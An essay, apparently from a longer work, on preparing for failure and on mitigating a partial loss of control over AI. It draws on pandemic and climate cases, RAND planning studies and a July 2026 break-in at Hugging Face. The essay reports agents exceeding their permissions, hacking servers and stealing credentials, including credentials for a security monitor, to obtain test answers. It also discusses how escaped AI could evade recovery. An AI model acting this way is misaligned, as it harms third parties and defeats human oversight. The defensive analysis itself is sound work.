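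New Zealand had planned poorly for failure too. The Spinoff reported that a royal commission found the government had no "plan b" when Delta arrived and had not made the best use of the "breathing room" that elimination gave it. New Zealand was lucky that Delta forced it to change course several months before Omicron arrived, because in Hong Kong the first variant to break through was Omicron, which nobody could contain.

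Some critics think New Zealand gave up on eliminating COVID-19 too early. The World Socialist Web Site (2024) objects that the government ended the Auckland lockdown against the advice of its own public health experts. Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge of the COVID-19 response, said "we lost the room in Auckland" as people stopped following the rules. The website cites a poll in response, in which 85% of people supported elimination, but a newspaper published that poll on 2 September, about two weeks into a lockdown that lasted more than three months. The New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Phase Two Main Report* (2026) describes a public increasingly tired of restrictions. According to Hunt (2026), in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced*, the commission judged the decisions appropriate but parts of the response slow.

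A stricter lockdown might have eliminated Delta. Hong Kong's experience suggests that it wouldn't have kept Omicron out for long, so it would have gained a few more months, which could still have been valuable. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre thinks that keeping infections low through 2021 probably saved lives, because most people avoided Delta, which was deadlier than Omicron, and had time to get vaccinated. It also acknowledges how much this burdened Auckland.

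### Why people keep going

"Escalation of commitment" is a well-known psychological explanation for why people admit failure late. People respond to bad results by putting more into the course they chose, hoping to recover what they have lost. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played executives deciding how to invest a company's money. Those who had made an earlier investment themselves and then learned that it had gone badly put the most money into the same choice again.

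The finding is famous, but it has not replicated reliably. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat it. One had mixed results. In the other, 365 participants showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. In a review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), Staw described the causes of escalation as "complex and often conflicting".

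Escalation also explains these cases rather poorly. Ardern's government had staked its reputation on elimination, yet it changed course within seven weeks of the first Delta case. Hong Kong's officials did resemble Staw's students in January and February 2022, when they tightened measures that were failing. But they made their worst mistake earlier, before they had any bad results to respond to. Containment had worked for almost two years, and a plan for its failure must have seemed unnecessary. An AI company whose monitors have caught every escape it knows of could make the same mistake without being attached to a failing plan.

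### A collapse declared too early

Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, made the opposite mistake. In his July 2018 paper *Deep Adaptation*, he told people who worked on sustainability that climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse in the near term (Bendell, 2018). He defined collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security and meaning. An academic journal had turned the paper down, and one reviewer had asked him not to dishearten readers. By his own account, people downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

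The science available at the time did not support Jem Bendell's argument in *Deep Adaptation*. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020), Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, themselves part of the climate movement, checked the two processes his argument depended on.

- **Arctic ice.** Bendell cited a scientist who expected ice-free summers to increase the warming from carbon dioxide by half, which would be about 0.4°C. Later estimates put the effect at 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which had already happened.
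- **Methane.** Bendell feared that thawing ground and seabeds would release enough methane to make warming unstoppable. They release roughly 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, while the use of fossil fuels releases about 100 million.

People therefore still controlled most of the warming. Nicholas and colleagues also accuse Bendell of treating "non-linear" change as if it were unstoppable. They pointed out in July 2020 that COVID-19 had spread exponentially and New Zealand had stopped it. Omicron later showed that some outbreaks are unstoppable, but that depended on how infectious the variant was, and nobody could have told from the shape of a curve alone.

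Bendell replied in openDemocracy that the rebuttal misrepresented him 26 times, and that he had called work on cutting emissions "more critical than ever". In his revised edition, released 13 days after the rebuttal, he concedes that the paper "does not prove the inevitability" of collapse. He describes his followers as people who think collapse is "likely, inevitable or already unfolding", which covers both pessimists and fatalists.

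Nicholas and colleagues thought the paper would discourage activists. They cited the survey by Mayer and Smith, which can't show that fatalism stops people from acting. Their logical argument is better. Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that featured Bendell's work, breaks the law to make governments act. Nicholas and colleagues wrote that if collapse were certain, it would make no sense to rebel against governments that were about to fall apart.

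Yet some of the group's leading members said the paper had made them more active. Andrew Medhurst, who worked for a pension company in 2018, became Extinction Rebellion's finance director. "Giving up? No chance!" he wrote to the BBC. Sarah Lunnon said her activism had increased. *Does anticipating societal collapse motivate pro-social behaviours?* (Bendell and Cave, 2020) collected these statements and surveyed members of the online groups that grew out of the paper. Asked about their emotions, 22% said taking part had made them less apathetic and 2% said it had made them more apathetic.

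The survey is very weak evidence. Bendell and Cave received 275 replies after inviting more than 10,000 people, and readers who had despaired and drifted away were unlikely to be among them. They also asked how belonging to the groups had affected people, not how expecting collapse had. Nearly three-quarters of respondents felt less isolated, but company might have cheered them up whatever they believed about the climate. Bendell and Cave nevertheless claimed to have refuted the idea that expecting collapse doesn't motivate people.

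Statements from activists are more informative, because they show what these readers took from the paper. Lunnon wrote that "the future is not yet set". Rupert Read, a spokesman for the group, said that preparing for a possible collapse could motivate people to try to prevent it. Gail Bradbrook, one of the group's founders, noted that some members preferred "extremely likely" to "inevitable". All three thought action could still make things less bad, or at least allowed that it might. Bendell's alarm moved them, but they didn't accept the part of his message that would have made protest pointless.

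Nicholas and colleagues accept that the paper had this effect on some people, but nobody knows how many others it discouraged. They report that Bendell's largest Facebook group discouraged any discussion of cutting emissions, so some of his readers may have given up on that goal even though he says he never asked them to.

The paper also drew attention to a neglected subject. In 2020, hundreds of academics signed a letter calling for frank discussion of the risk of societal collapse. Inside Climate News' *In Deep Adaptation’s Focus on Societal Collapse, a Hopeful Call to Action* describes the letter as an outgrowth of Bendell's movement. But the signatories called collapse a "risk", and Bendell could have started the same discussion without calling it inevitable.

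### Whether a new task makes the difference

Admitting failure may do the most good when it gives people a new task without ending the old one. This seems to have happened in New Zealand, where Ardern's announcement in October 2021 made vaccination more urgent while Auckland's lockdown slowed the virus. The activists who welcomed Bendell's paper also prepared for collapse while continuing to campaign against emissions.

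However, the rule fails in two ways. Singapore did well without having to admit defeat, because it had never expected containment to last. New Zealand did eventually abandon containment. It had stopped trying to contain the virus by February 2022, and Hong Kong's experience with Omicron suggests that continuing would have achieved little.

The cases better fit a different rule, which is to start preparing for failure while prevention still works, and to continue prevention until the preparations are ready. Following it doesn't require anyone to declare defeat. In the summer of 2021, Hong Kong's officials could have said that containment was working but might not keep working, and that people over 80 should get vaccinated now. A climate campaigner in 1992 could have supported both emission cuts and sea walls. The evidence for this rule is still weak, because it comes mainly from comparing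 three places that differed in many other ways.

This advice would also be harder to follow for AI. Hong Kong already had a vaccine and only had to persuade people to take it. Nobody has anything as reliable for dealing with AI systems that have escaped oversight, so anyone preparing for that would have to develop a response as well as start early.

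## Planning studies for a partial loss of control

People responding to escaped AI systems would have to rely on whatever still worked, which could be a great deal after a partial loss of control. An AI agent might copy itself onto stolen servers while courts, power companies and most other AI systems carried on as before. People could then use the systems they still controlled to find and stop the agent. The severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rises to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The institute thinks loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantly, which would give people some time to act at the lower levels.

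### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. For AI, mitigation consists mostly of response and resilience. The fit isn't exact, because engineers who stop an escaped system before it does serious harm have prevented a catastrophe, even though they didn't prevent the loss of control.

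A danger must get through all three layers of defence to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of three numbers. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, a 40% chance of then becoming global, and a 10% chance of then ending in extinction. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. Cutting the last number from 10% to 5% halves the risk to 1%, while cutting the first by the same five points, from 50% to 45%, only reduces it to 1.8%. Planners should therefore ask which of the numbers they can halve with the fewest resources.

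Some layers of defence aren't worth funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global at once and leaves almost no room for response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When harm spreads in steps, there is more room for response, and they recommend detecting the damage early, preparing plans that can be carried out quickly, and making sure that the disaster can't disable the response. Plans for a power cut, for example, shouldn't exist only on computers. A plan for escaped AI agents has the same weakness if the people carrying it out rely on a messaging system that the agents can read.

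### Plans for an emergency

Governments have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study of the US federal government, included loss of control among its three scenarios. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Beyond listing such incidents, officials need to know how to recognize them and how to respond.

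Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, examined those practical questions for the research organisation RAND. They found gaps at each stage:

- **Detection.** Experts don't agree on which warning signs matter. Governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and anyone can modify an open-source model unobserved.
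- **Escalation.** Nobody has set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Planning studies for a partial loss of control recommend an agreed definition of loss of control, regular exercises for developers, protection for whistleblowers, and containment measures that are quick and flexible. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. Most of these measures are cheap compared with building an AI model. The recommendations also depend on strong assumptions, namely that developers notice the problem, tell someone promptly, and can still shut the system down.

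Officials may not know at first that they are dealing with AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents were spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons. Attribution, or finding out who or what is behind an attack, emerged from the participants' discussions as a key need. A government that wrongly blames a rival state could retaliate against a country whose help it needs.

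*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* criticizes the literature for dealing almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. For cases where people could never regain control, it recommends investing in resilience immediately, to restrict what an AI system could attack. This protection doesn't depend on defeating the AI later, but power companies, banks and hospitals have to pay for it before any loss of control has happened.

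### Nuclear pulses and switching off the internet

Some planners have considered far more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also from RAND, Vermeer (2025) imagined an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. He looked for weapons that the United States could use alone, quickly and with global reach, and assessed three candidates.

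| Option | Intended effect | Main costs and side effects | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on | Widespread power failures, and possibly nuclear war | Other nuclear powers don't retaliate, and people recover faster than the AI |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can't spread or coordinate its copies | Disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Network operators cooperate, and people can organise without the internet |
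| Specialised AI tools | They use up the AI's computing resources or delete it | The tools may themselves escape control | Developers can build tools that work and stay obedient |

Vermeer roughly estimates that covering the mainland United States with a high-strength electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Metal-clad buildings can cut the strength of the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. The explosions would look like a nuclear first strike to other countries.

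Shutting down the internet is less destructive but hardly more practical. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points, where operators pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. Attacking the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is another option. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But people need website names much more than a clever AI, which could use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

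Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing the scenario matters most. His analysis is good evidence against improvising a rescue from a worldwide loss of control. It is much weaker evidence about a partial loss, because he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre. He says such measures would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. He also required the United States to be able to act alone, which rules out most of the international cooperation that would make a shutdown easier.

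His results also show how preparation could make a response less harmful. A hospital that can run for a week without the internet would suffer much less from a shutdown, and officials would be less afraid to order one.

### Adapting to AI that people can't recall

Emergency plans deal with a crisis, but some AI systems might remain outside anyone's control for years without causing one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle of adaptation that suits this situation. Society identifies the risks, works out possible responses, puts the best ones into practice, measures how well they work, and starts again. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

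If AI agents kept breaking into small companies' computers, for example, security firms could study the attacks, test defences and release an update, then see what the agents did next. Bernardi and colleagues recommend, among other measures, using AI in cyber defence. The cycle of studying attacks and updating defences depends on people getting several chances to learn, which they may not get if the AI moves fast. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the pace of change makes the cycle especially hard to carry out.

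The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) tries to measure resilience with methods from natural disaster research. Researchers first define what a society needs to withstand and which resources and abilities should help, then look for ways to measure them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents. Such measurements could show a government where its society is weakest. Disaster researchers can compare their scores with how towns fared in many floods and earthquakes. But there have been few comparable AI incidents, so nobody knows how well a high score predicts recovery from one.

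Resilience is now a fairly mainstream recommendation. In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents, so they want stronger infrastructure and institutions that can deal with unfamiliar threats. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent and treats resilience as part of how countries compete. They all assume that governments, companies and markets keep functioning, which is reasonable only if the loss of control is partial.

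### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of partial failure followed by recovery. OpenAI's agents took private data, but people stopped them within days. The incident roughly fits what Stix and colleagues call "deviation", their mildest degree of loss of control.

Hugging Face stopped the agents before it knew whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI software that sorts through its security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company removed the agents from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help because their safety rules couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack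 from someone planning one. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

The response therefore depended on an AI system that still worked and obeyed its users. It also shows that a safeguard meant for prevention can hinder mitigation. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model of their own before they need it.

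OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | What people at the companies knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes its evaluations |
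| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has already contained |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and most of the other dates are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert came two weeks before the break-in, so stopping the evaluation then might have prevented it. The leaders who handled the incident in early July didn't know about the May observations or understand what they meant. Somani and colleagues had described this gap in escalation a year earlier.

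Attribution came four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion and about a week after it discovered it. It happened because OpenAI investigated its own systems and told Hugging Face what it found. If the agents had been running on stolen servers, there might have been no developer to recognise them.

OpenAI also notified the owners of other services its agents had used. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the internal research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. It then paused one kind of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

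The most useful change is that staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, they apparently let activity continue unless they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and tests that use tools. It says its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitors with knowledge of this incident, and the next one may look different. OpenAI had more trouble with its agents in September.

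Outsiders can't fully check this account of the response. OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates cover the break-in but exclude the missed warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July.

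Recovery was also easier than it might be next time. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, not to survive, and OpenAI could switch them off because they ran on computers it controlled. Even so, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform and for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Agents resisting recovery could have used those credentials to watch the people looking for them.

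### Dividing effort between prevention and mitigation

The three-world wager left out worlds where control is already partly lost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the outcome is still open, a 40% chance that control is partly lost but people can limit the damage, and a 50% chance that effort makes no difference. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for full human control, one unit of effort adds two points if spent on prevention in an open world and one point if spent on mitigation in a partly lost world.

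Prevention is then worth 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points, and mitigation is worth 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 points. Mitigation is twice as valuable even though it achieves half as much where it works, because it is four times as likely to be needed.

This doesn't mean everyone should switch to mitigation. The first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so later work achieves less. For example, each extra unit of effort might add half as much as the one before.

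| Unit of effort | Gain if spent on prevention | Gain if spent on mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Fifth | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

With only one unit to spend, a planner should choose mitigation. With five, the planner should spend three on mitigation and two on prevention, which gains 1.0. Spending all five on mitigation gains about 0.78, and spending them all on prevention gains about 0.39. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their three layers. A mix is usually best because returns diminish, as long as the budget is large enough to use up the best opportunities in one layer.

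The mix also depends less on pessimism than one might expect. Suppose an optimist reverses the probabilities, giving open worlds 40% and partly lost worlds 10%. Her best division of five units is four for prevention and one for mitigation, which differs from the pessimist's by only two units even though they disagree profoundly about whether it is too late.

Past spending also matters. If the literature favors prevention as heavily as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* claims, people may already be doing the most promising prevention work. On the pessimist's figures, if three units have gone to prevention and none to mitigation, the next unit is worth 0.025 in prevention and 0.4 in mitigation, sixteen times as much.

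Not every project has diminishing returns. The campaign that needed 61 of 101 supporters achieves nothing with 40, so moving a third of its members to emergency planning could make it fail. People shouldn't divide a project like that, but they can still divide the field's resources by funding some projects fully and others not at all.

### Whether preparation weakens prevention

The calculation assumes that work on mitigation does not affect prevention. Moral hazard would undermine this assumption. If AI companies believe that governments can clean up after an escape, they may take more risks. Al Gore once had a similar fear that sea walls would reduce the pressure to cut emissions.

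Even a small effect would matter. Suppose an open world is worth 60 points on average and a partly lost one 20. If the first unit of mitigation makes developers slightly more careless and so shifts one percentage point of probability from open worlds to partly lost ones, the loss is 0.01 × (60 − 20), or 0.4 points, which cancels everything that unit gained.

The best-known experiment on moral hazard in climate policy found the opposite effect. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz told some of their more than 650 participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly offset global warming. This group did more to reduce emissions than the rest, apparently because they found the technology threatening. Hearing that governments are discussing nuclear explosions to stop a rogue AI might likewise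 make people more worried about AI.

But the participants were private individuals, who gain little from global warming. An AI company has a stronger reason to be careless, because it earns money by moving fast and other people would bear much of the harm from an escape. Moral hazard can also affect policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient whatever course AI takes, and says the strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. A government could use it as an excuse not to slow down, although nothing in the strategy rules out slowing down as well.

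Some officials might decide that prevention is hopeless even if emergency planners do nothing to encourage that view. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports what 24 US experts thought, in early 2025, of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. The experts were doubtful about most of the measures, and grew more doubtful over three rounds of questions. They answered well before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed what governments are willing to do.

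Successful prevention can also make people complacent, so that they neglect mitigation, as may have happened in Hong Kong. A failure that people survive can strengthen prevention, as when OpenAI held back its largest training run after the break-in.

Governments can reduce moral hazard by choosing measures that are expensive for careless developers. A rule that a serious alert automatically stops a training run limits the damage from an escape and gives the developer a reason to avoid alerts by making its systems safer. The developer might instead switch off its alarms, so someone outside the company would have to check that they work. A publicly funded clean-up team gives the developer no reason to be more careful unless the developer has to pay for it.

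### Facing a far more capable adversary

Mitigation might also achieve nothing against an AI much more capable than the people trying to stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate adversary can anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. The same problem recurs throughout Vermeer's analysis of shutting down the internet, where each method might work against ordinary software but fail against a clever AI that finds another route.

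Researchers disagree about whether this makes defence hopeless. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic that practical safeguards could protect important infrastructure even from superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would protect people from escaped AI and also from a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Solving alignment would not protect against the second threat. This is an argument that such a defence would be valuable, but it is not evidence that anyone can build one.

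A planner can include this objection in her calculation. If half of the partly lost worlds contain an AI that no preparation could stop, the first unit of mitigation is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same as the first unit of prevention, so she should divide her effort equally. If nine-tenths do, that unit is worth only 0.04, and she should put three units into prevention before putting any into mitigation. The AI's strength therefore matters as much as the probability that control is partly lost.

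The possibility of a partial loss of control affects which mitigations to choose. If escaped agents are much more capable than people, people will probably fail to track them down. Water systems that staff can run by hand and backups that aren't connected to any network are harder for an AI to get round, and they are also useful in ordinary cyberattacks. They wouldn't protect anyone for long from an AI that could take over factories and the physical world. But before it can do that, a system may spend some time outside human control when it still depends on electricity and computers that people can switch off.
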